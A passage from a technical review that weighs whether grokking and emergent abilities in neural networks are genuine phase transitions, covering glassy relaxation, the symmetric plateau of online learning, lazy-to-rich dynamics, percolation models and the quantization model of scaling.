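Chan and colleagues then adapted a method from simulations of glasses, where swapping the identities of particles speeds up equilibration. Whenever the fractal dimension fell below 1.1, they swapped random pairs of weights within a layer, about one pair per hundred weights. They undid a swap only if it raised the training loss above that of the untrained network. With the swaps, the network generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Large random noise had a similar effect.

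The speed-up shows that the delay is not a fixed property of the task, but noise would also help a network escape from a metastable state. The three measurements are not specific to a glass either, because a network drifting down a long, flattening valley would also move slowly and in a straight line, and nearby copies of it would stay together. The path became less straight only after the network had generalized, so generalization did not require a random search.

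Another account of the delay, Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, disagrees about noise. They trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and report that noise of equal strength in all directions did not induce grokking. In their explanation, the generalizing valley is at first too sharp for the optimizer. Gradient descent with step size η overshoots if the curvature exceeds 2/η. AdamW divides its steps by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε a small constant, so the condition becomes

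curvature < 2(√v + ε)/η.

The delay lasts until v has grown enough. At p = 41, where the delay was longest, the curvature was 721 times the initial limit. The delay disappeared at p = 67 and above, although Zhang and colleagues saw clear grokking in a transformer at p = 67. A sharp valley can still have high entropy, because the condition concerns only the steepest direction and entropy depends on all directions. But the conflicting results on noise and on p suggest that no single kinetic account yet covers both architectures.

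### The symmetric plateau

The glass studies give no formula for the delay, but an older mechanism does for online learning, where the student network sees a new example at every step. David Saad and Sara Solla analysed this mechanism in 1995 for soft committee machines, two-layer networks that sum the smooth outputs of a few hidden units. When the number of input dimensions d is large, the overlaps between student and teacher units follow deterministic equations in the rescaled time t = n/d, where n is the number of steps.

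*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) summarizes what they found. The error falls at first, stays on a long plateau and then falls again. On the plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. Exchanging two student units changes nothing, so the gradient gives no unit a reason to specialize. But this state is unstable. Let R be a unit's overlap with the teacher unit it will eventually match, S its overlap with the others, and D = R − S. Near the plateau,

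dD/dt = λD, and so D(t) = D₀e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. The student leaves the plateau when D is of order one, after a time of about (1/λ)·ln(1/D₀).

For random starting weights, D₀ is typically about 1/√d, which makes the delay (1/2λ)·ln d. As d grows, the curve moves to the right but doesn't get steeper, because the final growth from small D to large D takes the same time whatever d is. If time is divided by ln d, though, the curves approach a step as d grows, so an unstable fixed point is enough for the plateau to pass the rescaled-time test.

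The length of the plateau depends on the number of hidden units and on the learning algorithm. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that when the student has more hidden units than the teacher, the plateau's length grows in proportion to the number of hidden units in the student, while the error on the plateau stays the same. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found no plateau when they used a low learning rate and natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the output. Vicente and Caticha, in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, also shortened the plateau, with an update rule that amplifies small differences between units.

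Each example is new, so training and test error are equal on average. The plateau therefore explains the sudden late learning in grokking but not the memorization that comes before it.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, include the memorization. Their starting point is that a network can sometimes fit its data while its weights hardly move. Its output is then close to a linear function of the change in the weights,

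f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ are the starting weights and ∇f is the gradient with respect to them. This is lazy training, in which the network only reweights its initial features, as a Gaussian process does. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Their main example has D input dimensions and computes

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

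The target is ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed direction. The constant ε sets how well the initial features suit this target, and α sets how lazy the network is. With a large α, a tiny movement of the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its data without changing its features. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² so that networks with different α start fitting at the same speed. The weights then move at a speed proportional to 1/α.

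A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, and a rich one on the order of D. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between the two. With 50 examples, the network never generalized. With 120, it first fitted them with a mostly linear function, which raised the test error, and only later turned its weights towards β. With 500, training and test error fell together. Raising α lengthened the delay continuously, and grokking required neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

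The same control works in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. With weight decay of 1 and α = 0.5, the transformer generalized late. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. But the transformer departed from the linear approximation early and still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues regard a lazy start as sufficient but not necessary for grokking.

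They give no formula for the delay, but a network with four weights is enough to show how it can scale. Let f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where each coefficient is β_i = u_i² − v_i². All four weights start at s, and weight decay shrinks them at a slow rate κ. The true rule is f = x₁, and the only training example is x = (1, ½) with label 1. The gradient pushes u_i and v_i by equal factors in opposite directions, so their product is unaffected by the data:

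c = u_i v_i = s²e^(−2κt).

Solving for the coefficients gives β_i = 2c·sinh(θx_i), where θ takes the value that fits the example. While c is large, θ is small and the coefficients are proportional to the inputs, which is the lazy solution, (0.8, 0.4). As c shrinks, θ grows. Because sinh grows exponentially, the larger input's coefficient increases relative to the other, and the coefficients approach the true rule, (1, 0).

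| c | Coefficients | Test error | Time for s = 10, κ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0 (just after fitting) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 0.19 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | (0.87, 0.26) | 0.09 | 3,450 |
| 0.01 | (0.95, 0.10) | 0.01 | 4,600 |

The network fits its example within 0.01 units of time, and the test error then barely moves for more than 2,000 units. This delay is about ln(s)/κ, where s is the scale of the initial weights and κ is the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay halves the delay, and Kumar and colleagues find the same inverse proportionality in earlier grokking experiments. Making the initial weights ten times larger adds 2,300 units to the delay but doesn't change the shape of the fall in test error. If time is measured in units of ln(s)/κ, the fall becomes a step as s goes to infinity, even though the network never has more than four weights. A singularity in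 rescaled time is therefore evidence of a phase transition only if it appears as the size of the system goes to infinity.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two stages more generally, as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift among the weights that fit the data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the change from the first stage to the second a phase transition. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as just a case of badly chosen starting weights, since making them smaller relative to the target removes the delay.

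### The equilibrium theorist's reply

Someone who holds the equilibrium view can accept most of this. On that view, the phases determine whether generalization is favoured, and the dynamics determine how long it takes to appear. Calling a memorizing network out of equilibrium implies that its equilibrium is some other state, just as calling water supercooled implies that it is below its freezing point.

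Zhang and colleagues' data support this division. Their third task, x³ + xy² + y, uses the same network and training fraction, but even its highest-entropy states do not generalize. A few rare states reach about 20% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing. An optimizer that relaxes towards equilibrium would not learn this task however long it ran.

*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* calculates what these networks learn at equilibrium from a fixed data set. It finds transitions at which the hidden units specialize, and describes them as counterparts of the online plateaus that arise from the same symmetry. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* also measures specialization at equilibrium by the same difference, R − S. But the correspondence is loose, because natural gradient descent can remove the plateau, while the equilibrium transition does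 not depend on the algorithm.

The reply is also incomplete if a network never gets near equilibrium. What it learns then depends on the path it takes, so we can't tell even whether the network generalizes from knowing the favoured state.

### Where the predictions differ

The proposed mechanisms imply different amounts of variation in the delay between runs. For the plateau, the starting value D₀ varies randomly between runs, which shifts the escape time by an amount that does not grow with d. If there is a single unstable direction, the standard deviation is about 27% of the mean delay at d = 1,000 and 15% at d = 1,000,000. Escape over a barrier is random throughout, so the standard deviation is about as large as the mean.

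| Cause of the delay | How the delay grows | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric plateau | with the logarithm of the input dimension | shrinks relative to the delay |
| Lazy-to-rich drift with weight decay | with the logarithm of the starting weights, divided by weight decay | small |
| Barrier that grows with system size | exponentially with size | about equal to the delay |
| Glassy relaxation | no formula yet | no formula yet |

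Varying the training fraction can distinguish an equilibrium transition from a purely kinetic effect. If generalization is favoured at every fraction but takes longer with less data, the apparent threshold should keep falling as training gets longer. Ten times as much training should lower it by about six percentage points, if the delay keeps growing at the rate Power and colleagues measured and each 1% of data they removed is one percentage point of the full table. If there is an equilibrium transition, the threshold should stop falling at some fraction. Entropy sampling could test this without long training runs. Zhang and colleagues sampled only at a training fraction of one half, but sampling at lower fractions would show whether the accuracy of the highest-entropy states collapses below a certain fraction of training data.

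Bi and colleagues found that networks trained on tables of different sizes share a boundary that sharpens as p increases, and they argue that this fits a transition better than generic glassy slowdown. They averaged over the end of each run to capture the settled state, but no run was longer than 40,000 steps, so they would count a network that generalizes at step 100,000 as one that does not generalize. Only longer runs near the boundary can show whether the boundary stays in place.

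## The case that emergent abilities are percolation-like transitions

Large language models see most of their training text only once, so their abrupt gains need a different explanation from grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. The most developed proposal is that these gains resemble percolation, in which scattered links suddenly join up across a whole network.

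### From Anderson to language models

Wei and colleagues called the onset of an emergent ability a phase transition, citing a 1987 paper on AI systems by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg. They wrote that emergence in general occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They took this idea from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who based it on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

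Anderson's argument did not depend on suddenness. As Krakauer and colleagues explain, he was interested in how large systems often break the symmetry of physical laws and then need a new description of their own. For example, the laws for a magnet's spins are the same for up and down, but a cold magnet points one way, and its magnetization describes it better than a list of spins would. In *Emergence*, a review covering physics, biology and the social sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as a property of a system that its parts lack. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

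McKenzie nevertheless credits Wei and colleagues with making the phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous". This is too generous, because their paper collects curves of accuracy against scale, and neither the curves nor Anderson's essay provides a way to tell a transition from a crossover.

### The two roles of model size

The main difficulty is that model size is both the control parameter and the size of the system. In magnetism the two are separate, and adding atoms at a fixed temperature never takes the magnet through a transition.

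A plot of accuracy against the number of parameters contains only one curve. If accuracy rises around 10 billion parameters, a larger model is a point further along that curve, and there is no separate size variable to increase that could make the rise steeper.

Scale has more than one component. Wei and colleagues compare two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which both did much better than chance on a broad test of knowledge. The models used similar training compute, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, so one could vary compute and parameters separately. But both quantities affect what a model can learn, and neither is obviously the size of a system that otherwise stays the same.

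Another option is to enlarge the task. Suppose a task has a size K, such as the number of facts it involves, and learning it takes more resources as K grows. One can then divide the resources by the amount needed at each K and check whether the curves steepen as K increases. Percolation has this structure, with the number of nodes as the system size and the density of links as the control parameter.

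### How a random graph percolates

Take n nodes and link pairs of them at random, so that each node has c links on average. Let S be the share of nodes in the giant cluster, the one connected cluster that contains a finite share of a very large graph. A node is outside this cluster only if none of its links leads there. When n is large, this has probability exp(−cS), so

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 is always a solution, and for c below 1 it is the only one. There is no giant cluster at c = 0.9, but it contains about 18% of the nodes at c = 1.1 and 58% at c = 1.5. Just above the threshold, S ≈ 2(c − 1), so the transition is continuous with exponent β = 1. The magnet's exponent is 1/2 because up-down symmetry removes the m² term from its equation. S has no such symmetry, so the S² term remains.

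The change also gets sharper as the number of nodes, n, grows. At c = 1, the largest cluster contains on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, so its share of all nodes is roughly 0.1 when n is a thousand and 0.01 when n is a million. The range of c over which the transition is smoothed out shrinks at the same rate.

For language, the useful version has two kinds of node. Suppose there are 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, and each possible link between an entity and a property exists with probability p. An entity has 4,000p properties on average, and each of these leads to about 1,000p further entities. Two steps therefore multiply the number of entities reached by 4,000,000p². The cluster keeps growing if this factor exceeds 1, which puts the threshold at

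p = 1/√(1,000 × 4,000) = 0.0005.

The threshold is 2,000 links out of 4 million possible. At twice the threshold, or 0.1% of all pairs, the giant cluster contains 91% of the entities and 60% of the properties. Someone who has seen those pairs could then infer about 54% of all pairs by assuming that any entity and property in the same cluster go together.

The share of pairs that can be inferred rises slowly at first, as the square of the distance from the threshold, because it is the product of two shares that each grow in proportion to that distance. Ten per cent above the threshold, it is still below 3%. If an ability depends on such inferences, percolation theory predicts that it will appear at a definite point and grow from there without a jump.

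### An artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this idea on a small transformer in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They also proposed a stricter definition of emergence than that of Wei and colleagues. The new definition requires several tasks to improve together, at the same time as the model learns some structure behind the data that those tasks require.

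Their artificial language has a grammar and two sets of restrictions on meaning. Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb. Descriptive constraints determine which properties an entity can have, much as a man can be tall but a telephone cannot walk. The main version has 900 entities and 18,000 descriptive properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of its valid properties. The test covers all valid pairs, including those that never occur in training.

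The network generated sentences freely in 80% of its training examples. In the rest, it either put scrambled words back in order or wrote a sentence containing given words. Each step used 128 new sentences, so the amount of data grew with training time.

The network learned the grammar after about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on relative constraints rose suddenly from almost zero to nearly perfect, and its performance on the other two tasks improved shortly afterwards. Accuracy on descriptive constraints stayed just above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. After several thousand steps it began to climb, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and reached 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network that had only memorized pairs would have scored about 15% when the climb began, and 20% at best.

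They explain the climb by percolation. Suppose the training sentences mention a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking. No sentence mentions a stoic lawyer, but a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walking" and "man". Ringing occurs only with telephones, so no path connects it to "lawyer". As the network trains on more pairs, small clusters of linked words merge until most of a class forms a single cluster.

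With |E| entities and |K| properties, the percolation transition should occur after about √(|E||K|) distinct entity-property pairs. If training supplies new pairs at a steady rate, the step at which descriptive accuracy starts to rise sharply should grow as the square root of the number of properties.

### How well the prediction held

Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, |K|, from 14,800 to 38,800. As expected, the learning of grammar and relative constraints hardly changed, while descriptive accuracy rose later when there were more properties. When they divided the number of training steps by √|K|, the starting points of the rise lined up. The same exponent of 0.5 worked with 1,800 entities.

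For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the starting points lined up with an exponent of 1.5, and with 1,800 entities the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues can't explain this, but they suspect an interaction with other things the network has to learn. So the theory predicts when the network learns the underlying structure, but not when this ability, which depends on that structure, appears. Emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' sense are more like unscrambling, which they list as an example, than like learning the underlying structure.

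The range of sizes is also narrow. The largest number of properties is 2.6 times the smallest, so the predicted shift in the starting point is only a factor of 1.6. This makes it hard to rule out similar exponents, some of which correspond to mechanisms without a transition. Lubana and colleagues point out that percolation applies exactly only if the network can follow paths of any length. If it follows at most three links, the share of pairs it can infer is at first about p³|E||K|, which rises smoothly with p. While this share is small, the number of training pairs needed to reach a given share grows as |K|^(2/3). The same calculation for other path lengths gives the following shifts.

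| Longest path followed | Training pairs needed grow as | Shift from 14,800 to 38,800 properties | Singular in a large system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link (memorized pairs) | K | 2.6 times | no |
| 3 links | K^(2/3) | 1.9 times | no |
| 5 links | K^(3/5) | 1.8 times | no |
| any length | K^(1/2) | 1.6 times | yes |

Distinguishing a shift of 1.6 from one of 1.8 requires precise starting points, but the experiment averaged only three runs per setting. A hundredfold range of |K| would make the last two rows much easier to tell apart, because their shifts would be 10 and 16.

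The absolute position of the threshold is also a problem. Lubana and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, which gives the network about 32 pairs per step. The threshold for the main version is √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,000 pairs, so the network would pass it after about 130 steps if seeing a pair once were enough. The observed rise starts thousands of steps later. If the network has to see a pair four times, as they assume in their estimate for memorization, random repetition would put the threshold near 7,000 steps. That is about right, but repeats become rarer as the number of possible pairs grows, so the starting point would shift by a factor of about 2.3 across the experiment instead of 1.6. Simple percolation can therefore account for either the exponent or the timing, but it is hard to see how it accounts for both.

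The threshold for community detection, the problem of recovering hidden groups from a sparse network, scales with the same exponent as the percolation threshold. So the exponent is also consistent with the transformer learning to tell the ten classes apart, which is a different problem from connecting the members of one class.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested where the change happens, but not whether the change becomes sharper as |K| grows. The curves would also line up for a crossover whose position moved as √|K|. Lubana and colleagues note that the curves keep a very similar shape as |K| changes. This fits a crossover and a transition equally well, because the rounding in percolation would shrink by less than a third over such a small range of |K|. A more direct test would fix the share of pairs in the training data, train until accuracy stops changing, and repeat this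 for much larger languages.

Natural language may also percolate differently. Lubana and colleagues derive a more general threshold, which falls when some nodes have far more links than others. If the share of nodes with k links falls off as k^(−γ), with γ between 3 and 4, the exponent β becomes 1/(γ − 3), which is 2 for γ = 3.5. For γ below 3, their formula gives a threshold of zero in the limit of infinite size, so a giant cluster exists at any density of links. Word frequencies in real text are very uneven, but it is unclear which case applies.

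### One threshold for each skill

The percolation experiment used one network size, whereas Wei and colleagues' curves show how abilities change as models get larger. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses model size directly and explains why a model's average loss falls smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, such as facts or simple algorithms, each of which the model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that the k-th quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After a model has learned n quanta, the remaining reducible loss is the sum of the shares for the quanta it hasn't learned, which is proportional to n^(−α).

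If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If every quantum instead requires a fixed number of training examples, τ, the last one learned from D examples satisfies D·n^(−(α+1)) ∝ τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.4, ten times as many parameters reduce the removable loss to 40% of its previous value, and ten times as much data reduces it to 52%.

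The steps disappear from view because the nth quantum removes only about α/n of the remaining loss. For α = 0.4, the tenth quantum removes about 4% and the hundredth 0.4%. The steps also get closer together on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for model size. The thousandth step would be invisible in a plot of total loss, even if it took one skill from complete failure to perfection.

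Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity to demonstrate this. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask asks whether the number of ones among three particular task bits is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on data sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. On individual subtasks, the networks failed below a rough threshold of data or parameters and succeeded above it. The loss averaged over all subtasks followed a smooth power law.

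The exponents match less well than this picture suggests. On the same task, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that they depend on the Adam optimizer settings. With the best-performing settings, the exponents for parameters and training steps tended to lie between α/(α + 1), which the paper derives from the quantization model, and α, which its alternative, the Domino model, predicts.

In real language models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most individual words or word fragments falls at several scales instead of one. They interpret this as several quanta contributing to the same prediction. This interpretation may be correct, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce almost any smooth curve.

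### Is a single skill's threshold collective?

The quantization model assumes abrupt learning and does not explain it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, start one level lower and calculate how each skill develops during training. Their model already contains a function that solves each skill, and multiplies it by a product of two weights, a·b. Training only has to raise this product from a small starting value to its target, which is set to 1 here. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth speeds up until the target is near. With plenty of data, the learned share r of a skill that occurs with frequency p is

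r(T) = 1/[1 + (1/r₀ − 1)·e^(−2ηpT)],

where r₀ is the starting value, η the learning rate and T the training time. This is a smooth S-curve. If r₀ is 0.01, the skill is half learned at T = 2.3/(ηp), and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/(ηp), nearly twice as long as the wait of 1.2/(ηp) before it. A rarer skill comes later and takes longer to learn by the same factor, so on a logarithmic time axis all the curves have the same shape.

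Nam and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary two-layer network on five parity skills. They fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill, and the model then predicted when the network would learn the others. Similar calibrations worked for the amount of data and the network's width.

Nothing in this formula becomes singular as the system grows. The number of skills does not appear in it, because no two skills are active on the same input and each develops independently. Like non-interacting spins, a million skills would follow a million separate S-curves. Lowering r₀ makes the rise short compared with the wait, but even a network with four weights can show this sharpening in rescaled time.

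The model gives the same power laws as the quantization model, with the loss falling as T^(−α/(α+1)) in training time and as N^(−α) in the number of parameters. The exponent in training time is therefore the same whether individual skills are learned along S-curves or in perfect steps, so a smooth total loss that follows a power law with the predicted exponent is not evidence for or against transitions in individual skills.

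A threshold in model size is not collective here either. A model with N parameters of each kind contains the solutions to the N most frequent skills and no others, so skill number 1,000 appears abruptly at N = 1,000. It appears because the model now has room to store one more solution, and interactions between parameters play no part in producing the threshold.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that an ability belongs to the whole network and arises from cooperation among simple neurons, as emergent properties do elsewhere in nature. No single neuron recognizes a cat, but a network's output depends on many weights even when it changes gradually. For a collective transition, the units must also reinforce one another, so that the change becomes sharper as their number grows. Percolation has this property because the effect of a new link depends on the clusters that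 earlier links have formed.

A single skill can also have a sharp transition. In Nguyen and Barbier's calculation for wide networks, the student's overlap with each feature of the teacher jumps when the amount of data reaches that feature's threshold. Each jump is sharp because the student has to search over many dimensions, and this sharpness does not depend on interactions with other skills.

This suggests how to test a skill in a trained network. For sparse parity, one could keep three relevant bits, raise the number of irrelevant bits from a hundred to many thousands, and train each network to convergence on different amounts of data. If the skill has a collective threshold, then as irrelevant bits are added, success should rise more steeply when plotted against the amount of data divided by the threshold amount. The main experiments do not show this, because Michaud and colleagues used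 100 task bits throughout and Nam and colleagues mostly used 32. For language models, even choosing what to enlarge is difficult. Addition can be extended to longer numbers, but the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences has no obvious size.

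## The case that "phase transition" is a loose name for fast change

The objection common to both grokking and emergent abilities is that researchers have seen fast changes and described them with a word for singular ones. It is strongest when all the data come from a system of one size. Suppose accuracy A(x) rises steeply around x_c in a network of size L₀. In one imaginable family of larger networks the curve never changes, so A_L(x) = A(x) for every size L. In another it steepens in proportion to size,

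A_L(x) = A(x_c + (x − x_c)·L/L₀),

and becomes a jump in the limit. The first family has a crossover and the second a phase transition. At L = L₀ they coincide exactly, so no measurement at that size can favour either one, however steep the curve is and however many runs stand behind it.

### What researchers call a phase transition

In the loosest usage, the term describes the shape of a training curve. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) uses "phase change" for a bend in language models' loss curves, at the point where the models develop components that continue repeated patterns in a text. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) lists under "Phase Changes" the finding that the chess program AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, a period twice as long as the training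 before it. Neither usage refers to a limit of infinite size.

Another usage borrows the phase diagram, which in physics maps the stable phase at each temperature and pressure. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) draws such maps for small networks, with learning rates and weight decay on the axes, and sorts each run into one of four phases. A run is "comprehension" if training and validation accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps and less than 1,000 steps apart, and "grokking" if the gap is longer. It is "memorization" if only training accuracy passes 90% in time, and "confusion" if neither does.

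The maps are useful in practice. They show, for example, that a network memorizes when its later layers learn much faster than its representation of the inputs, and that better settings can remove the delay. But their boundaries only mark where a waiting time crosses a chosen cut-off. A run with a gap of 999 steps is in one phase and a run with a gap of 1,001 is in another, even if the two networks behave almost identically. The boundaries also move if the experimenter waits longer, unlike the boundary between ice and water. Power and colleagues' best-known run, the standard picture of grokking, needed close to a million steps to generalize, so it would count as memorization under these cut-offs.

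Liu and colleagues also report a phase transition in the training fraction, and this claim is more substantial. Their task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, and their network represents each number by a vector E. If the training set contains both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, training pushes the network towards E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃. With enough such equations, the only solution spaces the ten vectors evenly along a line, and the network can then add pairs it has never seen. The calculated probability that a random training set forces this solution rises steeply around a training fraction of 0.4. Trained networks also begin to find the solution quickly around that fraction.

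They show this for only ten numbers, and counting the equations suggests that the threshold would be a smaller fraction of all pairs for a larger set. For p numbers, the solution requires p − 2 independent equations. A sum that occurs in g training pairs supplies g − 1 of them, so a training set that covers all 2p − 1 possible sums needs at least 3p − 3 pairs. That is 27 of the 55 possible pairs for p = 10, or 49%, but 297 of 5,050 for p = 100, or 6%. A small training set that omits some sums can need somewhat fewer pairs. There may be a real transition here, but its control parameter is probably closer to the number of pairs per number than to the training fraction.

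Another use of the term relies on measurements inside the network. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured how much a network's neurons work together. They used the O-information, which compares the entropy of a group of variables with the entropies of its parts. It is negative when synergy dominates, as with two random bits and a third that is 1 only when the first two differ. Any two of these bits are independent of each other but together determine the third, and the O-information is −1 bit. It is positive when redundancy dominates, as with three copies of one random bit, which give +1 bit.

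Clauw and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 250 neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With a weight decay of 2, synergy peaked shortly before the network generalized. With a weight decay of 0.1, it rose, fell and rose again. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or more showed lower synergy and never grokked. An early peak might therefore help forecast grokking, although they want more tests before relying on it.

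A peak in synergy that accompanies a sudden change resembles the susceptibility peak at a phase transition. To count as one, it would have to grow with system size, but Clauw and colleagues used the same p and the same width in all their runs, with five random seeds per setting. They leave larger networks to future work. Their plots also rescale synergy to run from 0 to 1, which would hide any growth of the peak between sizes.

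### A standard for using the term

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proposes conditions for calling a change a phase transition. The claim needs an order parameter, preferably one other than the metric it is meant to explain. If only test accuracy changes, the transition may be a property of the test. An internal quantity that changes first, such as the strength of particular wave patterns in a network that performs addition, ties the claim to a mechanism. The researcher must then check that the change becomes "sharper or more stable" under controlled changes of data, width, regularization or compute.

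This is stricter than most current usage but less strict than the procedure of Bi and colleagues, who reject width as a measure of size. The phrase "or more stable" is also a weak point, because a crossover can be stable.

Under Zhao's formal definition, an ability is a candidate for emergence if its curve A_s(λ) is smooth for every finite s but approaches, as s increases, a function that changes sharply at some λ_c. The index s can stand for model size, training time or another quantity. A single smooth equation can meet this definition, so Zhao is right to note that meeting it does not yet prove a new mechanism.

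### How smooth growth comes to look abrupt

In logistic growth, the source of Nam and colleagues' S-curve for single skills, the strength a of a feature follows

da/dt = a(1 − a/s)

in suitable units of time, where s is the final strength. Starting from a₀, the feature reaches half its final strength after a delay of about ln(s/a₀). It takes ln 9 to get from 10% to half and another ln 9 to get from half to 90%, so the rise takes ln 81 ≈ 4.39 whatever the starting strength.

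| a₀/s | Delay | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise divided by delay | Length of the rise on a logarithmic time axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 4.39 | 0.64 | 0.29 decades |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 4.39 | 0.32 | 0.14 decades |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 4.39 | 0.21 | 0.09 decades |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 4.39 | 0.16 | 0.07 decades |

The rise in the last row takes exactly as long as in the first, but the curve looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical, especially on the logarithmic time axis of most grokking plots. As with the network of four weights, the curves approach a step when time is divided by the delay. They therefore satisfy the formal definition above if ln(s/a₀) is treated as the size, even though a single feature cannot produce collective behavior.

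The logistic curve sharpens much more slowly with size than a mean-field magnet's transition does. If the starting strength is proportional to 1/√d, as on the symmetric plateau with d input dimensions, going from the first row to the second takes a million times as many dimensions and only halves the relative width. A magnet with a million times as many spins has a transition a thousand times narrower. With only ten times as many dimensions or spins, the logistic curve becomes about 14% narrower in relative time, while the magnet's transition becomes about three times narrower.

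### A delay made by the pass mark

The way researchers count correct answers can also produce a sudden rise in accuracy. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a student model with no hidden layer. Its output is a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs, and it learns to match a teacher that has different weights. It trains on N examples by gradient descent on the squared error. To measure accuracy on this regression task, they followed *Omnigrok* and counted an answer as correct when its squared error was below a tolerance ε.

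The student's error is the vector difference between its weights and the teacher's. In a finite sample, the inputs vary more along some directions than others. Along a direction where the training inputs have variance ν, the error shrinks as exp(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. That direction contributes ν·exp(−4ηνt) to the training loss but exp(−4ηνt) to the test loss, because new inputs vary equally in all directions. Directions with small ν add little to the training loss, and their error shrinks most slowly, so the test loss falls later than the training loss.

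With settings that Levi and colleagues used (nine dimensions for every ten examples, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001), their solution gives 95% training accuracy after about 2,400 steps and 95% test accuracy after about 23,000.

| Step | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.0086 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 20,000 | 0.00040 | 89% |
| 30,000 | 0.00008 | 99.9% |

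The loss declines steadily, with no special change as accuracy approaches 100%. With a tolerance ten times looser, the same run would have reached 95% accuracy at step 10,000. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how accuracy is defined and involves no shift from memorization to understanding. *Omnigrok* induced grokking by starting with larger weights. In this model, giving the student larger starting weights multiplies both losses by a constant, which has the same effect as a stricter tolerance. The solution also matched simulations of networks with one hidden layer, including some with tanh units.

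Other simple models grok too. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports delayed generalization in linear classifiers and Gaussian processes. It also reports that adding irrelevant input dimensions lengthened the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a weight penalty. None of these models has hidden layers in which a new mechanism could form.

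The pass mark cannot fully explain the jump in modular addition, because the test loss, which has no threshold, also stays high for thousands of steps and then drops. (Whether scoring rules create the jumps reported for language models is a separate dispute.) For modular addition, evidence against a sudden change has to come from inside the network.

### Gradual progress during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues provided that case by working out the algorithm of a network that had grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. It fitted its training examples early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

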